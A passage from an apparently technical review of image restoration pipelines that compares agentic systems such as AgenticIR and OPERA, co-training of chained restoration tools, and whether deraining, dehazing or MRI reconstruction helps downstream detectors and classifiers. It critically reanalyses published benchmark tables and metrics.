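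The later conference version of the same work adds to the comparison AgenticIR, which also removes one kind of damage at a time but checks each result and can undo a step. The table gives PSNR in dB.

| Mixture | Li and colleagues, single-damage tools only | AgenticIR | Li and colleagues, with the mixed-damage tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain and noise | 23.36 | 25.98 | 26.49 |
| Haze and noise | 14.42 | 22.55 | 23.40 |
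| Low light and noise | 7.69 | 20.12 | 19.97 |

AgenticIR comes within 0.9 dB of the mixed-damage version on all three, and is slightly ahead on the last. Stepwise removal in general therefore can't explain the drops to 14.42 and 7.69 dB. The cause must be the particular tools that Li and colleagues used, or how their agent chose them. The 2.0 dB gain on the other mixtures is a more reasonable estimate of the benefit of a mixed-damage tool, though part of that gain comes from the tool's training on mixtures, which the single-damage tools didn't get.

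### An exhaustive search of short chains

Most agents assume that each kind of damage needs one matching tool. *OPERA* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AgenticIR's) tested this assumption by trying every chain of one to four steps. The team applied eight mixtures of noise, rain, haze and blur to each of 15 clean images, which gave 120 damaged images. With one tool for each of the four kinds of damage, there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 possible chains per image.

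Zhu, Xie and colleagues scored every plan by five measures: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ. A plan counted as good if it ranked in the top 10% on at least three of them, including at least one that uses the clean reference image and one that doesn't. About 12 plans per image qualified. Of these, 60.0% used a tool for damage that the image didn't have, and 77.6% used the same tool more than once. The researchers conclude that both practices can help.

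These percentages are less striking when compared with those for all 340 plans. Only 64 plans use no tool twice, so 81.2% contain a repeat. If an image has two kinds of damage, 30 plans avoid both unneeded tools, and if it has three, 120 plans avoid the one unneeded tool. Averaged over the eight mixtures, 84.6% of all plans use a tool for damage the image doesn't have. Good plans repeat tools slightly less often than a plan picked at random, and use unneeded tools much less often.

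The same problem affects their direct comparison. For each image, they compared the best plan that used an unneeded tool with the best plan that used only matching tools. The plan with the unneeded tool won on 66.3% of the images, but there are many more such plans, so one would win on about 85% of the images if the ranking were random.

In a test of repeated steps, removing the duplicates from good plans worsened their average rank from 54.0 to 65.3. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated plans, because it compares each plan with a close variant of itself. However, the original plans had been chosen because they ranked well, so almost any change was likely to make them look worse.

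The search found that the best plan for an image sometimes repeats a tool or includes one that seems unneeded. For instance, an extra denoising step could remove grain that an earlier tool had amplified. The search results don't show that adding such steps usually helps.

### Co-training in OPERA

OPERA is a planner with 16 pretrained tools for noise, rain, haze, two kinds of blur, low resolution and JPEG compression, plus two simple brightening operations. The planner is a vision-language model that writes the whole chain at once, without inspecting any intermediate images. Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the quality of the final image.

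They then co-trained 15 of the tools on the planner's chains, using about 16,000 synthetic images with up to three kinds of damage each. As in RL-Restore, they computed the error on the final image and passed it back through the whole chain. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) was more complicated than RL-Restore's, combining the average pixel difference, two measures of similarity to the clean image (one of them LPIPS), and two no-reference scores, CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ.

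They tested the result on AgenticIR's 1,440 test images. Groups A and B have two kinds of damage per image, and group C has three. In each cell below, the first number is for the trained planner with the original tools and the second is for the same system after co-training.

| Measure | In the loss? | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR (dB) | indirectly | 22.32 → 24.81 | 22.28 → 24.63 | 20.75 → 23.04 |
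| SSIM | no | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.66 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | yes | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.31 → 0.20 | 0.47 → 0.30 |
| CLIP-IQA | yes | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.37 → 0.72 |
| MUSIQ | yes | 59.34 → 57.84 | 59.10 → 58.41 | 49.91 → 51.27 |
| MANIQA | no | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.28 → 0.25 |

The 2.29 dB gain on group C corresponds to a reduction of about 41% in squared error, far more than Yu and colleagues obtained. SSIM also rose, although the loss didn't include it, so the images became closer to the clean originals.

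Among the no-reference scores, CLIP-IQA nearly doubled on group C, while MANIQA, which wasn't in the loss, fell in all three groups. A network trained to raise a learned score such as CLIP-IQA can do so without making the picture better, so the jump is weak evidence of quality. The scores for individual mixtures support this reading. CLIP-IQA is between 0.79 and 0.88 on the 12 mixtures without JPEG compression, but between 0.30 and 0.43 on the four with it. JPEG removal isn't listed among the co-trained tasks, which may be why the scores on those four mixtures aren't inflated.

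A similar trade-off appeared when Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained the planner on CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ alone. On group A, CLIP-IQA rose from 0.46 to 0.53 and MUSIQ from 59.0 to 66.3, while PSNR fell by 0.67 dB.

### The lower scores in the ablation table

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. OPERA's ablation table includes the same two systems as the main table, but with lower PSNR:

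| Group | Original tools, main table | Original tools, ablation | Co-trained, main table | Co-trained, ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 22.32 | 21.53 | 24.81 | 23.26 |
| B | 22.28 | 21.22 | 24.63 | 22.81 |
| C | 20.75 | 20.27 | 23.04 | 21.85 |

Zhu, Xie and colleagues give no reason for the difference. SSIM is also lower in every group, by 0.01 to 0.02, while LPIPS, CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ barely change. This pattern could arise if Zhu, Xie and colleagues used full colour for the ablation. They compute PSNR and SSIM on brightness alone, which ignores colour errors, so switching to full colour would probably lower those two scores and leave the other three unchanged. But the other three do differ slightly, so the tables may also come from different training runs.

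Whatever its cause, the discrepancy between OPERA's tables affects the measured gain from co-training, which is 1.58 to 1.73 dB in the ablation table and 2.29 to 2.49 dB in the main table. It could also affect comparisons with other systems, because the main table uses AgenticIR's published scores. Comparisons within either table are more reliable.

### Cooperation or ordinary training

Zhu, Xie and colleagues credit the gain to the tools learning to work together. But the training images came from the same collection as the test images and had the same eight kinds of artificial damage, while the original tools came from other projects and were trained on other data. Fine-tuning them on images like those in the test would probably have helped even without connecting them in a chain.

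Two comparisons suggest that this effect is substantial. In the main experiment, images with one, two and three kinds of damage appeared in training in the ratio 1:3:5. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues used equal numbers instead, co-training gained only 0.41 to 0.67 dB, compared with 1.58 to 1.73 dB at 1:3:5 in the same table. All the test images have two or three kinds of damage, so the larger gain came from the training set that was closer to the test. (More mixtures also mean more long chains to practise on, so this comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.)

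The other comparison is with RL-Restore, where co-training added only about 0.25 dB. RL-Restore's tools had already been trained on the kinds of blur, noise and compression in its test, which left less unfamiliar damage for co-training to correct. The two systems also differ in many other ways, including the length of their chains.

There is also evidence that OPERA's tools learned more than the look of the synthetic damage. If each tool had only adapted to the synthetic noise, rain or blur, it should have improved on images with only that kind of damage, but the next tests show that it didn't. The benefit is specific to mixtures or to chains. However, a tool that runs first in a chain can also benefit from training on mixtures, and that benefit doesn't come from learning to handle other tools' output.

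A better control would train each tool separately, with the same number of training steps on the same mixtures. Comparing these tools with the co-trained ones would isolate the benefit of training on the intermediate images the chain actually produces. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Zhu, Xie and colleagues report such an experiment.

Changing the tools improved pixel accuracy more than changing the planner did. With the original tools, chains planned by GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored within 0.3 dB of those planned by OPERA's trained planner, although their LPIPS was noticeably worse (0.53 against 0.46 on group C).

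### Damage to clean images and the cost on single degradations

A chain often runs a tool on an image that doesn't need it, because the planner is mistaken or an earlier tool has already removed the damage. Zhu, Xie and colleagues therefore applied each tool to 100 clean images. They also tested each tool on 20 images that had only the damage it was built to remove.

| Test | Measure | Original tools | Co-trained tools |
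| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | PSNR (dB) | 40.80 | 48.11 |
| Clean images | LPIPS | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| Target damage only | PSNR (dB) | 28.62 | 28.50 |
| Target damage only | SSIM | 0.767 | 0.739 |
| Target damage only | LPIPS | 0.282 | 0.317 |

A PSNR of 40.80 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, and 48.11 dB to about 1.0. One unnecessary call to an original tool therefore does little visible harm on average, though a few tools may do much more. The harm can add up over several calls, and OPERA's planner calls an average of 2.8 tools for an image with one kind of damage and 4.4 for an image with three.

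The co-trained tools lost 0.12 dB on images with only the target damage, and their LPIPS was about 12% worse. Zhu, Xie and colleagues call these differences minor but list the trade-off among OPERA's limitations. The original tools may be the better choice for a user whose pictures mostly have a single problem.

The single-number denoiser from the theory section suggests why the two effects occur together. With signal and noise equally strong, it learned to halve its input. If two identical denoising steps are chained and trained together on the same data, with the error measured after the second, the best total factor is still 0.5, so each step learns to multiply its input by √0.5, or about 0.707.

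| Training | Factor per pass | Error after one pass | Error after two passes | Error on clean data, one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| As a pair | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 0.086 |

The paired version works better in a chain and damages clean data only about a third as much, but it is worse when used once. OPERA's results follow the same pattern. Its planner often repeats a tool (it applied deblurring more than once in 97.3% of cases), so co-training may have made the tools do less on each pass. If so, a co-trained tool can't be expected to do the whole job in one step outside its chain.

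### Real rain and real haze

The strongest evidence that co-training helps on data unlike the training data is a test on LHP, a collection of real rain images with clean references. OPERA had trained only on synthetically degraded images. With the original tools, it scored 25.85 dB, below all eight deraining networks in the comparison, none of which had trained on LHP. After co-training, it scored 30.93 dB, second only to FAD-Former at 31.27 dB, and its SSIM rose from 0.830 to 0.900.

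A gain of 5.08 dB on real images is hard to explain by similarity to the test data, but part of it may come from tools that change the images less. The clean-image test showed that the co-trained tools preserve undamaged areas better, which can raise PSNR even if the rain stays. Zhu, Xie and colleagues don't report the score of the untouched rainy images, which would help to settle this because a system that merely did less harm would score close to it.

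The test on real haze is less informative because the RTTS collection has no clean reference images. Compared with the original tools, co-training raised CLIP-IQA from 0.393 to 0.463 and lowered MUSIQ from 56.91 to 55.78. Both scores were part of the training loss, and they give conflicting evidence about whether the pictures improved.

### What co-training requires

Co-training reduces each tool's own error on the intermediate states that the chain produces, which is the term that the propagation bound couldn't predict. It requires access to the internals of every tool because training backpropagates the error through each network. Engineers therefore can't co-train a tool that is available only as a closed online service.

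The memory requirement also grows with the length of the chain. In OPERA, each additional tool needed 5 to 6 gigabytes more, and the longest chains had ten tools. Training took about two days on two GPUs with 96 gigabytes each, which many laboratories can afford. Updating the tools later may take more resources than this initial training, because replacing one tool changes the intermediate outputs that all later tools receive, and the team may then have to co-train the set again.

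## Studies of recognition and diagnosis after restoration

Many pipelines output a decision rather than an image. A car's software may remove rain from a camera frame before running a pedestrian detector, and a hospital's software may pass a reconstructed scan to a model trained to detect torn ligaments. In these pipelines, restoration is useful only if it reduces the final model's mistakes.

Restoration can make an image look cleaner and still remove cues that the last model needs. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that derainers smooth object edges, which lowers detection scores. Restoration can also change details in a misleading way. *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) shows a rainy picture in which a detector correctly finds a cow but, after deraining, detects a horse with higher confidence. *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points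 out that a face restorer relies on what faces usually look like, such as their symmetry, and may therefore distort the features that identify a particular person. Even an accurate restoration may be out-of-distribution for a model that has never trained on restored images.

### Haze removal before classification

Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, added haze of five strengths to Caltech-256, which has 30,607 photographs in 257 classes. They tested eight dehazing methods with three classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, AlexNet, in the heaviest haze. MSCNN was the best dehazing method in this test.

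| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Clear | 71.7% |
| Clear | Hazy | 21.7% |
| Clear | Hazy, then dehazed by MSCNN | 42.5% |
| Hazy | Hazy | 51.9% |

The clear-trained classifier scores 50 percentage points lower on hazy images. Training a classifier on haze recovers 30.2 of those points (last row), so they are a shift gap. The other 19.8 reflect the difficulty of hazy images. Dehazing helps substantially, recovering 20.8 points, but training on hazy images recovers more and needs no dehazer.

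When Pei and colleagues dehazed both the training and the test images, accuracy was about the same as when both sets were hazy. They got the same result on 4,610 real hazy photographs from the web. Their explanation is that dehazing adds no new information, which follows from the data processing inequality. Dehazing seems to have helped the classifier trained on clear images mainly by making the test images look more like its training data.

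They also compared the eight dehazers' ranking by classifier accuracy with their rankings by PSNR and SSIM. Across haze levels, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones) ranged from −0.31 to 0.36 for PSNR and from −0.52 to 0.69 for SSIM. With only eight methods, correlations below about 0.74 could plausibly be due to chance, and all of these were below that. But the classifiers had been trained on each dehazer's output and their accuracies were close together, which left little difference to predict. The result doesn't settle whether PSNR is a good guide for a classifier that hasn't been retrained.

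### Rain removal before object detection

Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which is averaged over the kinds of object and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. *Single Image Deraining* (2019) reports mAP for four detectors on two sets of real rainy images, one from driving and one from traffic surveillance. The driving set has 2,496 images, according to *Global Modeling Matters* (2025). The researchers used detectors trained on ordinary photographs, without retraining them. The "derained" columns give the range over five derainers.

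| Detector | Driving, rainy | Driving, derained | Surveillance, rainy | Surveillance, derained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.5 | 15.6–23.4 | 22.7 | 18.0–21.4 |
| YOLO-V3 | 27.8 | 23.8–26.7 | 23.3 | 18.7–21.8 |
| SSD-512 | 17.7 | 16.7–17.1 | 8.2 | 7.1–8.3 |
| RetinaNet | 23.9 | 19.3–21.7 | 12.8 | 9.4–10.9 |

Deraining lowered the score in 35 of the 40 combinations. Of the five gains, two were 0.1 points or less, and the other three came from Faster R-CNN on the driving set, where it was the weakest detector. *UG2+ Track 2* (2019) describes a similar test with five derainers retrained on the same training set, and almost all of them still lowered detection scores.

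These derainers may have failed because they were trained on synthetic rain, or because they removed useful detail along with the rain. The benchmark can't separate the two causes because there are no clean versions of the real images.

The same benchmark shows a conflict between visual quality and accuracy. Eleven people compared derained versions of 11 real photographs with rain and mist. Four of the derainers they rated were also used in the detection test on the driving set. The two that viewers liked best, DID-MDN and CGAN, gave the lowest detection scores of the four with three of the four detectors. The survey was small and used different pictures from the detection test, but *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) similarly concludes, from 2.5 million samples and 75 vision models, that quality measures based on human vision don't capture what those models need.

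Later results are more favourable to restoration. In *Towards Unified Deep Image Deraining* (2023), every derainer tested improved YOLO-V3's precision on the BDD350 dataset. In *CoRE-UIR* (2026), restoring aerial and satellite images recovered 75.7% of the mAP that a detector trained on clean images had lost to synthetic damage. Pham found that deraining 198 photographs of real rain raised average precision from 0.358 to 0.382. None of these studies repeats the 2019 test, so their more favourable results could come from better restorers or from easier images.

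Restoration can improve detection on average but still worsen it on many images. Pham damaged 200 photographs with noise, motion blur, rain or defocus at three strengths, and restored each of the 2,400 resulting images with the expert model for that damage. In 18.1% of cases, the detector missed more objects or had a lower F1 score (which combines missed objects and false detections) than before restoration.

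The effects were even more mixed within a single image. In a separate test on noisy images, Pham divided each image into 64 regions and applied the restoration to one region at a time. Of the regions that the restorer changed, 51.7% reduced the detector's error when restored and 48.3% increased it, and every image contained both kinds.

### Scanner artefacts and MRI diagnosis

A diagnostic model can be sensitive to changes that the scanner introduces before any restoration. In *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts* (2023), Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues trained a network to recognize ligament injuries, meniscus tears and cartilage damage in clean knee scans from fastMRI. They then simulated scanner faults, noise and patient movement in the test scans.

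Much of the loss came from batch normalization, which rescales a network's features using averages stored during training. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. If noise raises its mean to 14, the normalized mean becomes (14 − 10)/2 = 2, but later layers were trained on a mean of 0. MRI noise can cause such a shift because the final image shows only magnitudes, so noise brightens dark areas. Group and layer normalization compute their averages from the scan itself, which largely cancels a uniform shift.

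Madaan and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. With strong noise or spike artefacts (wave-like stripes from electrical discharges), networks with group or layer normalization scored 0.10 to 0.15 higher than those with batch normalization. The advantage was about 0.08 for uneven brightness, 0.04 for ghosting, and almost zero when the patient's whole knee moved. Changing the normalization method can therefore make a diagnostic model more robust without altering the images, although these artefacts were all simulated.

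PSNR is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction error changes a diagnosis. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a reconstruction of 320 × 320 pixels with a PSNR of 32 dB has a total squared error of about 65. If the reconstruction also erases a mark of 5 × 5 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 0.2, the total rises by 25 × 0.04 = 1. PSNR then falls by only 0.07 dB, even if the mark was the only sign of a tear and the diagnosis is lost with it.

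This calculation shows that such an error can happen, but it doesn't measure how often. The MRI reconstruction experiments described earlier measured image scores, not diagnoses. Madaan and colleagues measured diagnoses, but they added artefacts to finished images from full scans. Measuring the rate would require radiologists or a diagnostic model to read both the reconstruction and the full scan of the same patient.

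### Attributing errors to a stage

An engineer can look for the stage responsible for a chain's wrong answers by replacing one stage at a time, either with a naive version that does little or nothing or with an ideal one that gives the correct output. The haze experiment includes both replacements for the dehazing stage. With the same classifier, trained on clear images, accuracy is 21.7% with no dehazing, 42.5% with MSCNN and 71.7% with the original clear images. MSCNN therefore gains 20.8 of the 50 percentage points that perfect dehazing would, or 42%. The 75.7% reported for *CoRE-UIR* is calculated the same way.

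An ideal replacement also shows how much a better restorer could gain. In *Deep Variational Bayesian Modeling of Haze Degradation Process* (2024), a detector scores 68.5 mAP on hazy street scenes and 93.0 on the clean originals, so perfect dehazing would add 24.5 points. But a large remaining gap doesn't mean that the restorer is the stage to repair. Replacing MSCNN with an ideal dehazer would recover 29.2 points, yet training the classifier on hazy images gives higher accuracy than using MSCNN, without any dehazer.

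Attributions also depend on the state of the other stages. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) gives scores for drone images from *HazyDet* (2024), a benchmark with 11,000 synthetic hazy images and 600 real ones. The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN with and without the dehazer DehazeFormer.

| Detector | Hazy images | Dehazed images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on clear images | 55.4 | 61.6 |
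| Retrained | 68.0 | 68.6 |

(The review lists the 68.0 under training on dehazed images but names no dehazer for it, so that detector probably trained on the hazy images themselves.)

Starting from 55.4, dehazing alone gains 6.2 points and retraining alone gains 12.6. Together they gain 13.2 points, less than the 18.8 expected if their effects were independent. Dehazing adds 6.2 points to the original detector but 0.6 to the retrained one, because both changes repair much of the same mismatch. Averaging each change's gain over the two orders gives 3.4 points for dehazing and 9.8 for retraining, which add up to the combined gain. However, neither average predicts the gain from making only one of the changes.

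Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, try to separate the error that a stage makes from the error it passes on. They average the error over the available algorithms for one stage while optimizing the others, and subtract the error of the best complete pipeline. They then repeat the comparison with naive algorithms in the later stages. They model the propagated error as a fixed multiple γ of the stage's direct error α, so the total contribution is α + γα. For example, if the total is 0.13 and γ is 0.3, the direct part is 0.10 and the propagated part is 0.03.

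On medical and materials images, one study found that feature extraction, the first stage, contributed the most error, and that direct error outweighed propagated error. However, its derivation assumes that γ is constant along the pipeline, while its own estimates of γ fall from the first stage to the last, so the split is a rough guide at best.

### Retraining the last model

Retraining the recognizer on damaged images often makes restoration unnecessary. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) trained drone detectors on clean images, foggy images, or both. They then tracked drones through foggy videos, with and without first dehazing them with DehazeFormer. The table gives tracking accuracy for one video in the heaviest fog. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means as many errors as there are drones to find.

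| Detector | Foggy training images | Foggy video | Dehazed video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11n | none | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| YOLO11n | half | 0.566 | 0.663 |
| YOLO11n | all | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| YOLO11s | none | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| YOLO11s | half | 0.578 | 0.108 |
| YOLO11s | all | 0.771 | 0.759 |

Dehazing restored the performance of both detectors that had not been trained on foggy images. Of the four that had, it helped only one and ruined the tracking for another. One video is not enough to establish the size of these effects, but Pouladi and colleagues saw the same general pattern in their detection tests.

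Retraining on restored images also reduces the harm from a bad restorer. In the drone benchmark, the dehazer SpA-GAN lowered the score of the detector trained on clear images by 8.1 points. A detector trained on dehazed images still scored 4.9 points below the retrained baseline, perhaps because the dehazer had permanently removed detail.

Most of this evidence favours retraining because the recognizer was trained on the same kind of haze that appeared in the test. In the drone study, the dehazer was also trained on that kind of haze. Neither experiment shows whether retraining or dehazing works better on unfamiliar haze.

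### Training both models for the task

Task-driven training passes the recognizer's error back through the recognizer and into the restorer. This resembles the co-training of restorers in the previous section, but the final output is a decision, so the restorer learns to preserve what the recognizer uses, and its images no longer have to look good to a person.

*Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) compares several ways of training restorers and detectors together. It reports that, with two detectors, its method beats the others by 2.0 and 2.9 mAP on real haze and by 2.9 and 2.7 mAP on dark images. Guo, Wang and colleagues tested joint training on faces filmed through long stretches of turbulent air. All figures in the table are percentages, and each row adds to the one above.

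| Version | Genuine matches accepted | Right person in top 20 | Searches that miss the person (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restoration | 62.6 | 87.2 | 51.2 |
| Restore every video | 63.5 | 86.5 | 51.6 |
| Skip videos that are already clear | 63.3 | 86.9 | 49.9 |
| Train both models together | 64.1 | 87.4 | 49.9 |

Restoring every video improved one measure and worsened two. Skipping restoration for about 70% of the already clear videos gave an average gain of 0.57 points over no restoration, and joint training raised the gain to 1.0 points. Guo, Wang and colleagues claim gains of over 3% elsewhere in the paper, but this table doesn't support that figure. The table also gives no margins of error, so the ranking of its last two rows is uncertain.

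### Skipping restoration

TaskGuard, Pham's system, decides for each picture whether to keep the restored version. It computes how the detector's error would respond to a small change at each pixel, multiplies this by the change the restorer made there, and adds up the results. A negative total suggests that the restoration will reduce the error. Correct labels aren't available in use, so TaskGuard substitutes the detector's output on the restored picture. This is a weakness when the restored picture itself produces the wrong label, as with the cow, though TaskGuard did reject that restoration. The final decision also depends on the detector's confidence and the size of the restorer's changes.

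Pham trained the decision rule only on Gaussian noise. On motion blur, rain and defocus, the rule reduced the share of pictures on which restoration made detection worse from 18.3% to 11.6%, while keeping 98.8% of the average precision. On the 198 real rainy photographs, it accepted deraining for only 8 and still kept 78% of the gain. Restoring every picture gave slightly higher average precision in all these tests, so the rule is most useful where losing a detection matters more than gaining one.

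TaskGuard needs the detector's gradients, which a closed online service doesn't provide. Such a service also rules out retraining and joint training. An engineer using one can still apply a simpler filter, like the one in the face study, which assesses the input video before restoration and needs no access to the recognizer.

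## Benchmarks of agents that choose, check and undo tools

TaskGuard decides once whether to keep a restored image, whereas a restoration agent can decide after every tool it runs. If the agent rejects a result, it can try another tool or run the tools in a different order. This should help when an expert model fails on unfamiliar images, as long as the toolbox contains a model that works on them and the agent can tell good results from bad ones.

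### AgenticIR's loop

The agent that Zhu and colleagues built, AgenticIR, works like this:

1. An inspector grades seven kinds of damage on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Anything graded medium or above goes on the repair list. The inspector is DepictQA, the vision-language model that the team fine-tuned. (The software checks for the eighth kind, low resolution, by looking at the image size.)
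2. GPT-4 puts the repairs in order, with the help of a written summary of earlier trials.
3. The agent runs a tool for the first repair, and DepictQA grades that kind of damage again. If the grade is "very low", the agent accepts the result at once. Otherwise it tries the next tool.
4. If no tool reaches "very low" but some reach "low", DepictQA compares those results in pairs and the agent keeps the winner.
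5. If no tool reaches even "low", the repair has failed. The agent returns to the image as it was before the repair, and GPT-4 writes a new order that starts with a different one.
6. If the agent has tried every repair in first place and all have led to failure, it takes the best of the failed results and carries on with the remaining repairs.

Because of step 6, AgenticIR always returns an image, even when every tool has failed. The search records internally whether it succeeded, but the final output doesn't include that record, so the failure can go unnoticed.

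In one of the team's examples, undoing a step helps an agent restore a picture that is too small and slightly out of focus. The plan puts defocus deblurring before super-resolution, which usually makes sense, but here the deblurring tool smooths away too much. The agent undoes that step and runs super-resolution first. Many super-resolution models have also been trained on blurred pictures, so this tool can handle the slight blur too.

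### Failures that the loop can and cannot repair

The loop is most useful when one tool fails and another for the same job works. In the Darmstadt test on finished colour pictures, TNRD made the pictures slightly worse, while K-SVD improved them by more than 6 dB. An agent with both could switch from TNRD to K-SVD. AgenticIR's toolbox has six denoisers, including one for weak Gaussian noise and one for strong, which gives it some protection when a camera is noisier than expected.

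Having several tools for the same task helps less if they fail on the same images. Suppose each of four derainers fails on 30% of the pictures from a new camera. All four fail together on only 0.8% of pictures (0.3⁴) if their failures are independent, but on 30% if they all fail on the same pictures. AgenticIR's four derainers are MAXIM, MPRNet, Restormer and X-Restormer, and its motion deblurring tools all use the same four designs. If developers trained these tools on the same public datasets, their failures are probably far from independent.

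Changing the order of the tools does not always help. In the trials that GPT-4 summarized, noise remained in 38% of cases on noisy, JPEG-compressed pictures, whether denoising or JPEG artifact removal ran first. Only a better choice of denoiser could lower that rate.

The agent also never tries to repair damage that DepictQA fails to detect in the original picture. If DepictQA detects the damage but the tool leaves the picture unchanged, DepictQA should give the same grade as before and the agent should reject the result. Leaving the picture unchanged is a common response to unfamiliar damage, and it is how the Gaussian-trained denoiser responded to iPhone pictures.

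A tool that replaces one kind of damage with another is harder to catch. A denoiser might smear grain into a false texture that DepictQA doesn't recognise as noise, or remove fine detail along with the noise. In step 3 the agent asks only how severe the noise is, so an over-smoothed picture can pass immediately.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well DepictQA detects damage in their test images:

| Damage | Share of damaged images detected | Share of detections that were correct |
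| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 98% |
| Rain | 98% | 97% |
| Noise | 92% | 99% |
| Haze | 91% | 88% |
| Low light | 65% | 87% |
| Defocus blur | 65% | 82% |
| Motion blur | 52% | 88% |

Nearly half of the pictures with motion blur would get no motion deblurring. The team notes that the two kinds of blur often look alike, even to people.

These results are for familiar kinds of damage. The team fine-tuned DepictQA on 15,000 photographs to which they had added two to four kinds of artificial damage, and the test images have the same kinds. The fine-tuning set had no images that a restoration tool had already processed, yet DepictQA has to grade such images in step 3. DepictQA is also an expert model, so partly restored images can be out-of-distribution for it, just as they can for the next tool. The detection rates above are for the original damaged images, so they don't show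 how well DepictQA grades partly restored ones.

### What checking, rollback and recorded experience add

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of the loop by switching them off. The table gives LPIPS (lower is better) and MUSIQ (higher is better) for groups A and B, whose images each have two kinds of damage, and group C, whose images have three. The rollback columns cover only the 20% of cases in which the agent undid a step.

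| Group | LPIPS, checking off → on | MUSIQ, checking off → on | LPIPS, rollback off → on | MUSIQ, rollback off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.328 → 0.308 | 55.6 → 57.5 | 0.307 → 0.325 | 58.7 → 59.9 |
| B | 0.341 → 0.308 | 54.8 → 56.7 | 0.359 → 0.335 | 55.9 → 57.4 |
| C | 0.476 → 0.456 | 43.8 → 47.4 | 0.463 → 0.460 | 46.7 → 49.6 |

Checking improved both MUSIQ and LPIPS in every group. The evidence for rollback is weaker, because it raised MUSIQ in every group but worsened LPIPS in group A and barely changed it in group C. Since rollback happens in only a fifth of cases, its average effect over all images is less than 0.6 MUSIQ points.

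The recorded experience, a summary of trials included in the prompt, mainly makes the plans consistent. Without it, GPT-4 gave a different answer about whether to remove motion blur or JPEG artefacts first when the team swapped the two names in the question. The team then asked for a plan 60 times for each mixture, shuffling the names each time. With the summary, the order of the names no longer affected the plan for any of the 12 two-damage mixtures. Replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, made little difference to the restored images, so the planner's general ability doesn't seem to be what limits the results.

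But the summary describes how well these tools worked on artificially damaged images, as judged by DepictQA. A new camera could change which tool order works, and nothing in the loop updates the summary.

We can see what the whole agent adds by comparing it with two simpler procedures on the same test images. The first takes DepictQA's list of damage and picks the tools and their order at random. In the second, taken from the experiment on tool order, GPT-4 plans for the mixture of damage actually in the image, so the plan doesn't depend on DepictQA finding it.

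| Group | Measure | Random tools and order | Full agent | Planned order, true mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | PSNR (dB) | 20.90 | 21.04 | 21.14 |
| A | LPIPS | 0.337 | 0.315 | 0.275 |
| B | PSNR (dB) | 20.06 | 20.55 | 21.14 |
| B | LPIPS | 0.335 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| C | PSNR (dB) | 18.87 | 18.82 | 18.78 |
| C | LPIPS | 0.480 | 0.449 | 0.424 |

The agent gained at most half a decibel over random choices, and nothing in group C, but its LPIPS was better in every group. The procedure that started from the true mixture had an even better LPIPS. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this gap, and the two experiments may differ in other ways. If missed damage is the main cause, it reduced quality in groups A and B by more than all the planning and checking improved it. Current vision-language models may well detect damage better than the one in this 2024 system, and this comparison suggests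 that better inspection would help more than better planning.

The agent called an average of 3.4 to 4.8 tools per image, depending on the group, and took 48 to 78 seconds. When it could accept only results that DepictQA graded "very low", it called 7.0 to 10.5 tools and took about two to three minutes, but PSNR changed by less than 0.2 dB and LPIPS by less than 0.01. Either the first acceptable tool was usually good enough, or DepictQA's distinction between "low" and "very low" is only weakly related to image quality.

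OPERA plans the whole chain in advance and never inspects an intermediate result, yet it reports a higher PSNR on the same benchmark images, even with its original tools. Its toolbox is different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspection, but it does show that an agent can do well on familiar artificial damage without checking intermediate results.

Checking should matter more on unfamiliar images, but AgenticIR's measured results are all on artificial damage, and real photographs appear only as examples. In one, the agent treated an underwater picture with defocus deblurring, dehazing and motion deblurring, though it had no tools meant for such pictures. It is encouraging that the agent broke unfamiliar damage down into kinds it had tools for, but a few chosen pictures are too few to tell how often this works.

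### RestoreAgent and its narrow toolbox

In *RestoreAgent*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to choose restoration tools and their order. They artificially damaged photographs, tried every choice and order of tools on each one, and compared the results with the clean originals on four measures. They then fine-tuned a vision-language model on more than 23,000 examples to predict the best sequence of tools from the damaged photograph alone.

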